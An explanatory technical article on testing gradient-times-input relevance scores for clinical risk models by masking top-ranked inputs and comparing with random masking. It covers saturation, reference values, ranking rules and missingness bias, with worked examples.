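# Testing gradient-times-input relevance scores by masking top-ranked features and comparing with random masking

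## What the masking test is and why relevance scores need one

Clinical risk models use inputs from the health record, such as laboratory values, vital signs and age, to estimate a patient's probability of an event such as sepsis, a heart attack or death within a year. Many are neural networks, and people can't tell from reading a network's weights why it gave one patient a risk of 8% and another 60%. Relevance scores are an attempt to explain individual predictions by giving each input a number meant to show how much the model relied on it for that prediction.

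The masking test is the usual check on these scores. A tester blanks out the highest-scoring inputs, runs the model again, and checks whether the output changes more than it does after blanking out the same number at random.

Ou and Li (2026), in *SepsisLens*, describe a current model of the kind in question. Their network takes up to 96 hourly rows of 31 clinical variables from an intensive-care stay and estimates the chance that sepsis will begin within the next six hours. To say how well such a model sorts patients, researchers mostly report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It equals the chance that a random case gets a higher predicted risk than a random non-case, ties counting half. With $f$ for the model's predicted risk, $X^+$ for a random case and $X^-$ for a random non-case:

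$$\text{AUC} = P\big(f(X^+) > f(X^-)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(f(X^+) = f(X^-)\big)$$

Random guessing scores 0.5, and a model that ranks every case above every non-case scores 1. SepsisLens scored 0.939 on its main data set, so it ranked the case above the non-case in about 94 of every 100 pairs.

There are many recipes for relevance scores. Gradient × input is one of the simplest. It multiplies an input's value by the derivative of the model's output with respect to that input:

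$$R_i(x) = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Sorting one patient's inputs by score produces a local ranking. Averaging the scores over all patients and then sorting produces a global ranking. The two can differ a good deal. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of bicycle photographs. Wheels and handlebars are important for recognizing bicycles on average, but in a photograph where something hides them, the classifier must have used other evidence, perhaps the cyclist. Similarly, the laboratory test that ranks first across a hospital may be one that a particular patient never had.

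Masking means replacing an input's value with one that is supposed to carry no information, such as zero or a code for "never measured". In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, a study of a model built on blood tests, the researchers set one laboratory value at a time to zero, along with the flag marking it as measured, and recorded the change in AUC. They interpreted the change as a sign of how much the model had learned to rely on the value, not of the value's intrinsic importance. The distinction matters in medicine because a model can rely heavily on a laboratory value that plays no part in causing the disease.

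### Faithfulness and plausibility

Relevance scores can look right but be wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) therefore distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its prediction. Relevance scores are faithful to the extent that they match what the model uses, even if they look odd to a clinician.

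Suppose a model detects right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical wiring that widens and reshapes the QRS complex, the tall spike in each beat of an electrocardiogram. Someone draws the relevance scores over the trace as a coloured heat map, and the highest scores fall on the QRS complex. A cardiologist is pleased with the result because they would have looked in the same place.

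*Beyond Local Inspection* (Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues, 2026) measured what share of the relevance fell inside the region that diagnostic guidelines point to. For this condition, gradient × input put 90.0% of it there, against 31.9% for random scores. But a map made only from the height of the signal, without any model, put 60.7% there, because the trace is tallest in that region. Such a map could win the same approval when shown with any model, including a broken one. Gradient × input scores also tended to follow signal height, with a mean rank correlation of 0.57 over four conditions.

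A low share is just as hard to interpret. In myocardial ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, the guidelines point to the low, flat ST segment, and the share for gradient × input dropped to 47.7%, with chance at 38.1%. A cardiologist would call that a poor map. The scores may misdescribe a sound model, or they may correctly describe a model that has learned to use the wrong part of the beat. A hospital most needs to know about the second possibility, but cannot distinguish it from the first by looking at the map. Gumpfer and colleagues state that their comparison with guidelines measures only plausibility.

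The confusion matters wherever people act on explanations. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give the example of a clinician who uses an explanation to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. If the explanation is unfaithful, the clinician may rely on the model for the wrong reasons.

### No answer key

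We cannot check relevance scores directly against the inputs the model uses, because nobody knows which inputs those are. We can inspect every weight in the network, but the weights do not directly show which inputs mattered for which patient. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that anyone who knew which inputs mattered would not need to estimate importance. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, call this the "paradox of explanation evaluation".

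People have tried to decide by hand which relevance scores are correct, usually by outlining the object in a picture and counting relevance inside the outline as correct. This method can penalise scores that accurately reflect what the classifier uses. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from handwritten digits. The scores for a "3" were high on some blank pixels outside the pen strokes, which an outline of the digit would mark as mistakes. Yet when the researchers inverted the highest-scoring blank pixels, the classifier's support for "3" fell fast and the digit turned into an "8". The empty space on the left of a 3 distinguishes it from an 8, and the classifier had learned to use it. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) makes a similar point about a car on a road. If the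 classifier recognises cars partly by the road, judging relevance by a box drawn around the car penalises an explanation that correctly includes the road.

Testing whether explanations help their users doesn't show whether they are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. By the same argument, a trial in which doctors did better with heat maps would be evidence that the heat maps are useful, but not that they are faithful.

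Relevance scores have no answer key to check them against, so a masking test uses how the model behaves when its inputs change. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map as a set of claims about which parts of the input matter more than others. If the model relied on the top-ranked inputs, erasing them should change the prediction, while erasing the lowest-ranked ones should leave it roughly the same.

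This substitute commits the tester to one interpretation of a ranking. Suppose a model raises an alarm if either creatinine or urea, two blood markers of kidney function, is high, and a patient has high values of both. Masking creatinine alone changes nothing, so creatinine has no relevance if relevance means that the prediction depends on the input. It is fully relevant if relevance means that the input is enough to support the prediction, because the alarm remains when everything else is masked. Shanklin and colleagues prove that measures based on these two interpretations, known as comprehensiveness and sufficiency, can give better scores to opposite explanations of the same prediction. They don't recommend one measure over the other, and argue that the use of the explanation must justify the choice. The masking test measures dependence, which seems right for a doctor who wants to know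 whether the alarm would have sounded without the top-ranked inputs, but is less obviously right for other questions.

### The procedure

The test needs a trained model, whose weights stay fixed throughout, and patients whom the model did not see in training.

1. Score. Compute a relevance score for every input of every patient.
2. Rank. Sort the inputs from highest to lowest, either once for all patients (global ranking) or separately for each patient (local ranking).
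3. Mask the top k. Replace the k highest-ranked inputs, run the model again, and record the new AUC over all patients or the new predicted risk for each patient.
4. Mask k at random. Replace k randomly chosen inputs in the same way and record the same quantity. Repeat many times with fresh draws. The results form the random baseline.
5. Compare. Check whether the top-k damage exceeds the random damage, and by how much relative to the spread of the random draws.

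If $m$ is the quantity recorded, the comparison in the last step is between

$$D_{\text{top}}(k) = m_{\text{unmasked}} - m_{\text{top-}k\text{ masked}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad D_{\text{rand}}(k) = m_{\text{unmasked}} - m_{\text{random-}k\text{ masked}}$$

with $D_{\text{rand}}(k)$ averaged over the draws. Testers usually repeat the exercise for several values of k. Plotting $m$ against the share of inputs masked gives a masking curve, and faithful scores should make it fall early.

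*Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) defines a ranking as optimal if removing inputs in its order makes the output fall faster than any other order would. Trying all the alternatives is impractical, since 31 variables already give 169,911 different sets of five. The test uses random sets because they sample the alternatives with little computation and show how much damage masking does when inputs are chosen without any knowledge of the model.

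That damage can be large, as SepsisLens shows. Ou and Li took each patient's first correct alert, ranked the variables for that alert, and set the histories of the top five to the never-observed state. (Their ranking comes from components built into the network instead of gradient × input, but the test works the same way for any ranking.) This pushed 95.6% of the alerts below the alarm threshold. Masking five random variables, with 20 draws per alert, cancelled 84.3%, so the first figure alone would make the ranking look better than it is.

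The predicted probabilities were slightly less lopsided. Masking the top five variables lowered them by an average of 0.252, compared with 0.195 for a random five. The gap was clearer with a single masked variable, at 0.066 for the top-ranked one and 0.029 for a random one. Masking the five lowest-ranked variables lowered the probabilities by only 0.037. So the ranking carries information about the model, but a reader who saw only the 95.6% would have badly overestimated how much. *GARLIC* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses a random half of the inputs as the control for a model that predicts outcomes in intensive care, and reports that its result fell between those for the top-ranked and bottom-ranked halves.

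### Two quantities called AUC

"AUC" has two meanings in this literature. In SepsisLens and most clinical papers it means the ROC area, a property of the model, but in much of the work on images it means the area under the masking curve, a property of the explanation. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) uses it in the second sense, and so do Petsiuk and colleagues, for whom a low "AUC" is good when they delete pixels and a high one is good when they add them. The term is even more confusing when a clinical paper plots the ROC area against the share of inputs masked, because the area under that plot is itself calculated from ROC areas. It is safer to keep "AUC" for the ROC area and write "area under the masking curve" in full.

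Samek and colleagues avoid the clash by measuring the area over the curve, which they abbreviate as AOPC. If $x^{(k)}$ is the input after k masking steps out of L, then

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Big\rangle$$

where the angle brackets stand for the average over all test inputs. This is the average original score minus the average height of the masking curve, so for a given model and test set it ranks explanations exactly as the area under the curve does, with the direction reversed.

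### Where the test came from

The test began as "pixel flipping" in the 2015 work of Bach and colleagues, who inverted the pixels of handwritten digits, highest relevance first, and compared the fall in the classifier's score with the fall from flipping random pixels or pixels with relevance near zero. Samek and colleagues, an overlapping group, generalised the procedure to photographs by replacing small square regions with random values, one at a time, up to 15.7% of the image. They repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance and plotted each method's result relative to a random order. On one of three data sets, heat maps based on the size of the gradient did worse than the random order. Petsiuk and colleagues popularised the deletion curve in 2018, along with its reverse, the insertion curve, which tracks the predicted probability as pixels are added back to an empty or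 blurred picture. Random orderings had been used from the start, but Hooker and colleagues made beating them the standard for each method, asking whether it was "more accurate than a random guess", and they retrained the models on the masked data to find out.

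## Computing the scores and ranking the inputs

Gradient × input comes from the first-order Taylor expansion, a standard way of approximating a curve by its slope. Moving input $i$ by a small amount $h$, with the other inputs held still, changes the output by roughly $h$ times the slope:

$$f(x + h e_i) \approx f(x) + h\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $e_i$ has a one in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Setting the input to zero means moving it by $h = -x_i$. Substituting this and rearranging gives

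$$f(x) - f(x_{i \to 0}) \approx x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} = R_i(x)$$

The gradient-times-input score estimates how far the output would fall if input $i$ became zero and nothing else changed. A negative score predicts a rise. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) described the product in these terms. If the tester also masks with zero, the masking test checks the same change that the score estimates.

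Instead of estimating each input's effect with gradient-times-input, one can zero the inputs one by one and measure the effect directly. *Learning Latent Space Representations to Predict Patient Outcomes* did this with a mortality model, recording the drop in predicted probability for each diagnosis code, drug and laboratory result in a patient's record. This takes one run of the model per input, whereas a single backward pass gives the gradients for all inputs. Ranking by the measured drops would also make part of the masking test uninformative, because the top-ranked input would by definition cause the largest drop when masked alone.

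### Where the estimate is exact and where it fails

For a linear model, $f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, the slope is $w_i$ everywhere, and the score $w_i x_i$ is exactly the amount by which setting $x_i$ to zero lowers the output. Logistic regression is linear in the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the predicted risk. Suppose an invented model gives the log-odds of death as $-4 + 0.03 \times \text{age} + 0.5 \times \text{lactate}$, where lactate is a blood marker that rises when tissues lack oxygen. A 70-year-old with a lactate of 4 has scores of 2.1 for age and 2.0 for lactate, so the log-odds are 0.1 and the risk is about 52%. Setting lactate to zero lowers the log-odds by exactly 2.0 and the risk to 13%. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) note in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that people who debug linear models regularly inspect these products, which makes the gradient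 version a natural starting point for networks.

Networks are not linear, so the scores of several inputs need not add up to the effect of masking them together. For example, if $f = x_1 x_2$, the slope with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, so $R_1 = x_1 x_2$, and $R_2$ is the same. Each score equals the whole output, which is correct for masking one input alone, since setting either to zero makes the product zero. But the scores sum to $2f$, while masking both inputs lowers the output by only $f$.

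Double counting of this kind can make a ranking do worse than chance even when every individual score is correct. Suppose $f = x_1 x_2 + x_3 + x_4$, and for some patient $x_1 x_2 = 3$ while $x_3$ and $x_4$ are both 2. The scores are 3, 3, 2 and 2, and each equals the drop in output from zeroing that input alone. Masking the top two inputs lowers the output by 3, while masking a random pair lowers it by 4.5 on average.

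Gradient × input can also give a score of zero to inputs that matter. Let $f = \min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$ with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. The sum is 2, well above the cap, so a small change to either input leaves the output unchanged, and both gradients and both scores are zero. Masking one input leaves the output at 1, consistent with the zero scores, but masking both lowers it to 0. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network of this form to illustrate saturation, where the output has stopped responding to further evidence. The kidney alarm that sounds if either creatinine or urea is high behaves the same way. Saturation is a problem in medicine because the sickest patients often have several signs that support the same conclusion.

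A function can saturate even with a single input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU is the common network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. At $x = 2$ the function is flat, so the score is zero, yet setting $x$ to zero changes the output from 1 to 0.

Just above a threshold, the scores are instead too high. Suppose a model outputs the amount by which an input exceeds 10, and zero otherwise, so that $f = \text{ReLU}(x - 10)$. At $x = 10.1$ the output is 0.1 and the slope is 1, so the score is 10.1, about a hundred times the actual fall in output when $x$ is set to zero. At $x = 9.9$ the slope is zero, so the score is also zero.

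In 2017 Shrikumar and colleagues saw this effect in a network trained to recognise DNA patterns. Gradient × input scores jumped once a match passed a certain strength, so some weak matches looked far too important. On handwritten digits, however, gradient × input did about as well as integrated gradients, which avoids both saturation and threshold errors, and they inferred that these errors were uncommon there. A good result for gradient × input on one network is therefore weak evidence that it will work well on another.

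### Output, scale and sign

Before computing anything, someone has to decide which output to differentiate. Most clinical networks compute log-odds $z$ and convert them into a probability $p$ in the last step. By the chain rule,

$$x_i \frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p(1-p) \cdot x_i \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}$$

For one patient, $p(1-p)$ is the same for every input, so logit scores and probability scores give the same local ranking. The global rankings may differ because the factor varies between patients. It is 0.25 at a risk of 50% and 0.0099 at 99%, so averaging probability scores gives a patient at 50% risk about 25 times the weight of one at 99%.

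In 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues recommended computing relevance scores from the model's output before it is converted to a probability, because scores computed from the probability shrink when a patient has several redundant signs. Li, Gu and colleagues used the predicted probability of death in *XAI for In-hospital Mortality Prediction via Multimodal ICU Data* (2023). Either choice is defensible for a local test, but a paper that reports a global ranking should state which it used.

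Models with separate outputs for death and survival also need a check that the scores are computed from the log-odds, which are the difference between the two outputs. An input that raises both outputs equally has no effect on the predicted risk, but scoring the death output alone would still count it as relevant.

The meaning of zero matters more. Developers usually standardise laboratory values and vital signs by subtracting the population mean $\mu_i$ and dividing by the standard deviation. Zero then stands for the average patient. With $x_i$ in its original units, the score becomes

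$$R_i(x) = (x_i - \mu_i) \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

When the inputs are standardised, a patient with average blood sodium gets a sodium score of zero, however sensitive the model's output is to sodium. Without standardisation, the score would estimate the effect of having no sodium in the blood, which is incompatible with life.

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) isolates this effect with two digit classifiers that make identical predictions. One receives pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other receives the same values shifted to between −1 and 0. The classifiers have identical gradients but different gradient × input scores. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list zeros, the population mean and samples from the training data among the common reference points. They argue that papers should report which one they use because attributions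 are meaningful only relative to that choice.

Categorical inputs need particular care. If a model encodes the type of ward as a row of zeros with a single one, changing that one to zero describes a patient on no ward. Also, adding the same constant to every ward's weight and subtracting it from the intercept changes the scores without changing any prediction. Shrikumar and colleagues (2016) avoid this by centring each group of weights on zero.

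Diagnosis and drug codes usually enter a network as embeddings, lists of numbers that the network learns for each code. The gradient has one component for each number in the list, and the Taylor estimate for zeroing the whole list $e$ is the sum over its dimensions:

$$R_{\text{code}} = \sum_d e_d \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_d}$$

Positive and negative terms should be able to cancel in the sum, because masking a code removes all of its numbers together. Summing absolute values would not estimate the effect of removing the code.

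*Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (Du, Adamek and colleagues, 2026) sums over dimensions in this way, though with integrated gradients. It uses the average embedding of each demographic category and the middle of the range for laboratory values as references, rather than a zero embedding for everything. Age, sex and other demographic entries open every record, so a record without them is abnormal, and measuring against it could inflate their scores. *Group-Sparse Manifold-Aware Integrated Gradients for Multimodal Transformers on EHR Trajectories* (Amirahmadi, Etminani and Ohlsson, 2026) uses the mean input embedding as its reference and reports that this improved both comprehensiveness and sufficiency in models of heart failure and early death.

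The last choice is whether to rank by the signed score or by its absolute size. For example, a patient might have log-odds scores of +0.8 for a high lactate, +0.3 for age and −0.9 for a healthy blood pressure. Ranking by signed score puts lactate and age first, and masking them should lower the log-odds by about 1.1. Ranking by absolute size puts blood pressure and lactate first, and masking them should raise the log-odds by about 0.1. These two inputs matter most, but their effects nearly cancel, so a tester who recorded only the fall in predicted risk would wrongly conclude that ranking by size had found nothing.

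The ranking has to suit the quantity the tester records. Ou and Li ranked variables by their positive contributions, which makes sense for a test of what triggered an alarm. Li and colleagues measured the AUC and ranked variables by the absolute size of their contributions. This is also reasonable, because masking evidence that one patient is well can damage the ordering of patients as much as masking evidence that another is ill.

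### Two related methods

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues introduced in the same paper as pixel flipping, appears to work quite differently. It starts with the output and divides it among the neurons one layer below in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats the division until it reaches the inputs. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and the weight $w_{ij}$ connects it to neuron $j$, the basic rule is

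$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

In a ReLU network this turns out to be gradient × input. Once the intercept is included, the denominator equals $a_j$, which cancels against the same term one layer up. For a path running from $i$ through $j$ to an output $k$,

$$\frac{a_i w_{ij}}{a_j} \cdot \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{a_k} \cdot a_k = a_i w_{ij} w_{jk}$$

and the right-hand side is the activation times the slope along the path. The 2016 proof by Shrikumar and colleagues covers networks made of piecewise linear operations. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for ReLU networks by studying how each method shares out the joint effects of inputs. So a paper that compares the two on a ReLU network may be testing one method twice. Propagation rules that treat positive and negative contributions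 differently do give other scores.

The methods also give different scores with activation functions such as tanh, which flattens out at both ends. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that the propagation rule amounts to replacing the slope of each activation function with the ratio of its output to its input. For tanh at an input of 3, the slope is about 0.01 and the ratio about 0.33, so a saturated neuron that adds almost nothing to the gradient × input scores can still pass relevance down under the propagation rule.

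Integrated gradients deal with saturation by looking at more than one point. The method moves in a straight line from a reference input $x'$ to the patient's actual input and averages the slopes it meets:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. In the capped example, starting from zero, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each input gets 0.5. The threshold error also disappears. For $f = \text{ReLU}(x - 10)$ at $x = 10.1$, the slope is 1 only between 10 and 10.1, so the score is 0.1. Sundararajan and colleagues estimate that computing the scores takes 20 to 300 runs of the network.

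| Output and inputs | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients from zero | Fall when either input is zero | Fall when both are zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2x_1 + 3x_2$ at (1, 1) | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 2 or 3 | 5 |
| $x_1 x_2$ at (2, 3) | 6 and 6 | 3 and 3 | 6 | 6 |
| $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$ at (1, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

In these examples, gradient × input matches the effect of masking one input, while the integrated gradients scores add up to the effect of masking both. No method that gives each input one number can match both effects for the product or the capped sum, because the joint effect isn't the sum of the separate ones.

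The methods can disagree widely in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Even if a ranking by integrated gradients passes a masking test, a ranking by gradient × input may fail it on the same model.

### Changed gradients for transformers

Many recent health-record models are transformers, networks that process a record as a sequence and can use information from all the other entries when processing each one. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) traced the failures of gradient × input in these networks to two operations.

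An attention layer replaces each entry with a weighted average of the entries, $y_j = \sum_i p_{ij} x_i$, and computes the weights $p_{ij}$ from the entries themselves. Each entry therefore affects the result both directly and through the weights, and gradient × input adds the two effects, much as it does for a product. Ali and colleagues prove that the scores going into an attention layer need not have the same total as the scores coming out, so some layers can get too much credit and others too little.

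The other is layer normalisation, which rescales a set of numbers to have mean 0 and variance close to 1. Doubling all the numbers leaves the result practically unchanged, so the slope in the direction of the input itself is almost zero. The sum of the gradient × input scores is exactly that slope. With $\epsilon$ for the small constant that prevents division by zero, Ali and colleagues derive

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \text{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

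With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 0.00001$, only about a hundred-thousandth of the total relevance passes through. Individual scores may still be large, but the positive and negative ones cancel almost completely.

The remedy is to treat the attention weights and the normalising factor as constants when computing the explanation, so that no gradient flows through them, and then run ordinary gradient × input. This is simple to program, leaves the predictions unchanged and takes no longer to compute. Li and colleagues applied this version to their intensive-care model, where it did better than the plain version on charted events and clinical notes.

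Scores computed with frozen attention weights omit any effect an input has on those weights. Suppose a diagnosis of kidney failure affects a prediction mainly by increasing the model's attention weight on potassium. The diagnosis's score leaves out this effect. The scores estimate what masking would do if attention stayed fixed, but the model recalculates its attention weights when a tester masks the diagnosis. The masking test is a reasonable way to check whether the approximation is good enough.

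### Building a global ranking

A global ranking needs a rule for turning thousands of scores per input into one number. Let $R_i^{(n)}$ be the score of input $i$ for patient $n$, with zero for a code that the patient doesn't have. Three common rules are

$$\text{mean signed} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} R_i^{(n)} \qquad \text{mean absolute} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big|R_i^{(n)}\big| \qquad \text{top share} = \frac{T_i}{n_i}$$

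where $N$ is the number of patients, $n_i$ the number of records that contain the code, and $T_i$ the number in which it ranks near the top. The rules can produce completely different orders, as an invented example with 1,000 patients shows.

| Code | Records | Score where present | Mean signed | Mean absolute | Top share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 600 | +0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 60 of 600 (10%) |
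| Metformin | 200 | +0.5 in half, −0.5 in half | 0 | 0.10 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Acute pancreatitis | 10 | +2.0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 10 of 10 (100%) |

Hypertension comes first by the mean signed score, metformin by the mean absolute score and acute pancreatitis by the top share.

The signed mean has a serious weakness for laboratory values. In a linear model with standardised inputs, every input's signed scores average zero over the population used for standardising, because the standardised values themselves average zero. A ranking based on these averages would reflect only rounding error. Averaging over a selected group avoids this, as Li and colleagues did with patients who died. Du and colleagues instead split every laboratory test into low, moderate and high results and averaged each separately, so that a dangerous low value would not offset a reassuring high one.

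With the mean absolute score, opposite signs no longer cancel between patients, but they can still cancel between hours, depending on when the absolute value is taken. *Continuous imputation of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values* first sums each variable's signed scores over 12 hourly readings, then takes the absolute value for each patient, and then averages over patients. A variable with +0.4 in one hour and −0.4 in the next counts as zero, whereas taking absolute values first would give 0.8. Summing first better suits a test that masks a variable's whole history, since the two hourly effects would then offset each other.

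An input can have a large mean absolute score even if masking it barely changes the AUC. For example, in a linear model that uses unstandardised sodium, almost every patient has a value near 140, so their sodium scores are similar and large. Replacing sodium with zero shifts almost all patients' log-odds by nearly the same amount, so their order and the AUC barely change.

Both means depend on how often a code occurs, because they divide by $N$. Acute pancreatitis has 20 times the effect of hypertension on a patient who has it, but its mean is lower because so few patients have it. This weighting suits a test that masks a code in every record and measures the AUC over all patients, because a code found in 1% of records can't change the overall AUC much. It is less suited to finding the codes that have the largest effect when they occur.

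Dividing by the number of records containing the code would answer that question, but an average over ten patients is noisy. Du and colleagues discount rare codes by multiplying the average score by

$$\max\left(0,\, 1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of times the code occurs and $k$ a minimum that the user sets (a different $k$ from the number of masked inputs). With a minimum of 50, a code that occurs 50 times gets zero, one that occurs 100 times keeps half its score and one that occurs 5,000 times keeps 99%. The discount guards against flukes, at the price of making the ranking depend on an arbitrary threshold.

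### The pancreatic cancer model's rule

Zheng, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling*, used a transformer to estimate US veterans' risk of pancreatic cancer over periods of up to five years from their diagnoses and prescriptions. They computed integrated gradients for every code in a record, marked the highest 10%, and counted how often each code fell into that group. They then normalised the count by the code's overall occurrence so that codes would not rank highly merely for being common.

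The rule compares codes only within a record, so one patient with very large scores can't dominate the list. But it also ignores how large the scores are, so the top 10% of codes in a record where nothing mattered much count as much as those in a record with one decisive diagnosis. Zheng and colleagues reduced this problem by using only the 1,000 highest- and lowest-risk trajectories (stretches of a patient's history) in the training data, because they considered the scores for middling predictions less informative. The resulting list therefore describes the model's most extreme predictions and may not hold for patients near a screening threshold.

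Ranking codes by the share of their appearances that fall in the top 10% can still favor rare codes. A code that appears three times and ranks in the top 10% each time scores 100%, ahead of one that does so in 900 of 1,000 records. Longer records also contribute more top-ranked entries. In the development data, the median patient with cancer had 195 diagnosis entries and the median patient without cancer had 82, so the top 10% contains about 20 entries for the first and 8 for the second.

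Hypertension, diabetes and disorders of fat metabolism ranked highest in the published list of diagnoses, followed by acute pancreatitis. The first three are common among older people, which is a little surprising because the ranking rule was designed to stop diagnoses from ranking higher just for being common. The model may rely on them whenever they appear. Masking them in new patients, and comparing the effect with that of masking random codes of similar frequency, would help to test this.

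### Building a local ranking

A local ranking needs no averaging, but it should include only what the patient's record contains. Du and colleagues' model covers more than 65,000 diagnosis codes from the current US coding system alone, while a single input holds at most 512 entries. A code absent from the record cannot be masked. If the model represents it as a zero, its gradient × input score is also zero, and "removing" it changes nothing.

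A local ranking therefore gives no relevance to the absence of a feature, even when that absence is informative. Never having had diabetes may well lower a patient's predicted risk relative to the average, but the score for diabetes is zero, and the masking test can't reveal the omission because there is nothing to mask.

Laboratory values are harder to sort into present and absent, since many models fill in missing ones. Li and colleagues carried the last measurement forward or, if there was none, inserted a predefined normal value. They also gave the model a separate flag marking which values were measured. A filled-in value can have a score far from zero even though nobody took the measurement. The flag can too, because doctors order fewer tests for stable patients. It makes sense to leave out filled-in values when asking which measurements mattered, and to add the scores of a value and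 its flag if the test will mask them together.

If a record repeats an entry, such as listing metformin five times, the tester can rank each entry separately or add their scores and rank the drug once. Ranking and masking the drug as a whole usually gives a clearer answer, because masking only one entry may change the model's output little when the other four carry the same information.

In a signed ranking, a patient may have fewer than $k$ positive scores. Masking the top $k$ would then remove some inputs that were lowering the predicted risk, so it is better to stop at the last positive score and mask the same number of inputs in the random comparison. Saturation can also leave many inputs tied at exactly zero. Software often breaks ties by column order, which might rank age above the other tied inputs for no reason, so testers should break them at random.

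### Separate patients for ranking and testing

A test of a global ranking should use one group of patients to compute the ranking and another for the masking. With thousands of codes, many of them in only a few records, some will get high average scores by chance because of the particular patients who have them. Masking those codes in the same patients would support the ranking partly because of the same chance effects.

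The danger is greater when the scores or the averaging use the patients' outcomes. *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification* (2026) ranked inputs by how much shuffling each one changed the log-loss, a penalty for confident wrong predictions, on held-out test sets. This ranking identifies the inputs that helped on those test patients, so masking them would probably lower the AUC more in those patients than in new ones. Averaging over deaths alone, as Li and colleagues did, also uses the outcome. They say their 485 deaths come from the test data, but 485 is the number in the whole data set, and their table of the split puts 121 in the test portion.

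Training patients are also a poor source for the ranking, because a network may have memorised some of their peculiarities. It is safest to train the model on one group of patients, rank the inputs on a second and mask them in a third. The split has to be by patient rather than by record, because studies such as Zheng and colleagues' sample several overlapping histories from the same person. A local ranking needs no second group, because it concerns one patient's prediction and the tester masks that same patient's inputs.

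## Choosing what replaces a masked input

A network built for 31 inputs cannot run on 26, so a tester who masks five of them has to put something in their place. If $b_i$ instead of zero replaces input $i$, the Taylor estimate of the effect becomes

$$f(x) - f(x_{i \to b_i}) \approx (x_i - b_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Even with the same model, patient and ranking, the effect of masking depends on the replacement value. Replacing a blood sodium of 140 with 0 may change the prediction a great deal, but replacing it with 140 cannot change the prediction.

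### Records that resemble no patient

Masking can lower the AUC because the model has lost information, as the test assumes, or because the masked record is unlike anything in the model's training data. For example, if a tester replaces unstandardised vital signs with zeros, the record has a heart rate and blood pressure of zero, which describes a dead patient. The predicted risk may then rise sharply for reasons that have little to do with how the model uses vital signs in living patients.

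Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give an example from brain scans. Their network correctly found a tumour on an MRI image. When they blacked out irrelevant patches, it switched to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. They measure this skew, known as missingness bias, by masking inputs at random and comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after. With $q_c$ for the share of predictions in class $c$ on intact inputs and $q'_c$ for the share on masked ones,

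$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q'_c \log\frac{q'_c}{q_c}$$

If "tumour" made up half of the predictions before masking and a fifth afterwards, the bias would be 0.19. With no shift it would be zero.

The measure needs adapting for rare outcomes. If 5% of patients die, a good model that has lost most of its information will predict survival for everyone, so the class shares will shift even if the replacement works properly. The average predicted risk is a better measure. A well-calibrated model that handled missing inputs properly would keep this average near 5% however many random inputs it lost, because individual predicted risks would move towards the average. If random masking pushes the average to 20%, or to 1%, the replacement is acting as evidence of higher or lower risk.

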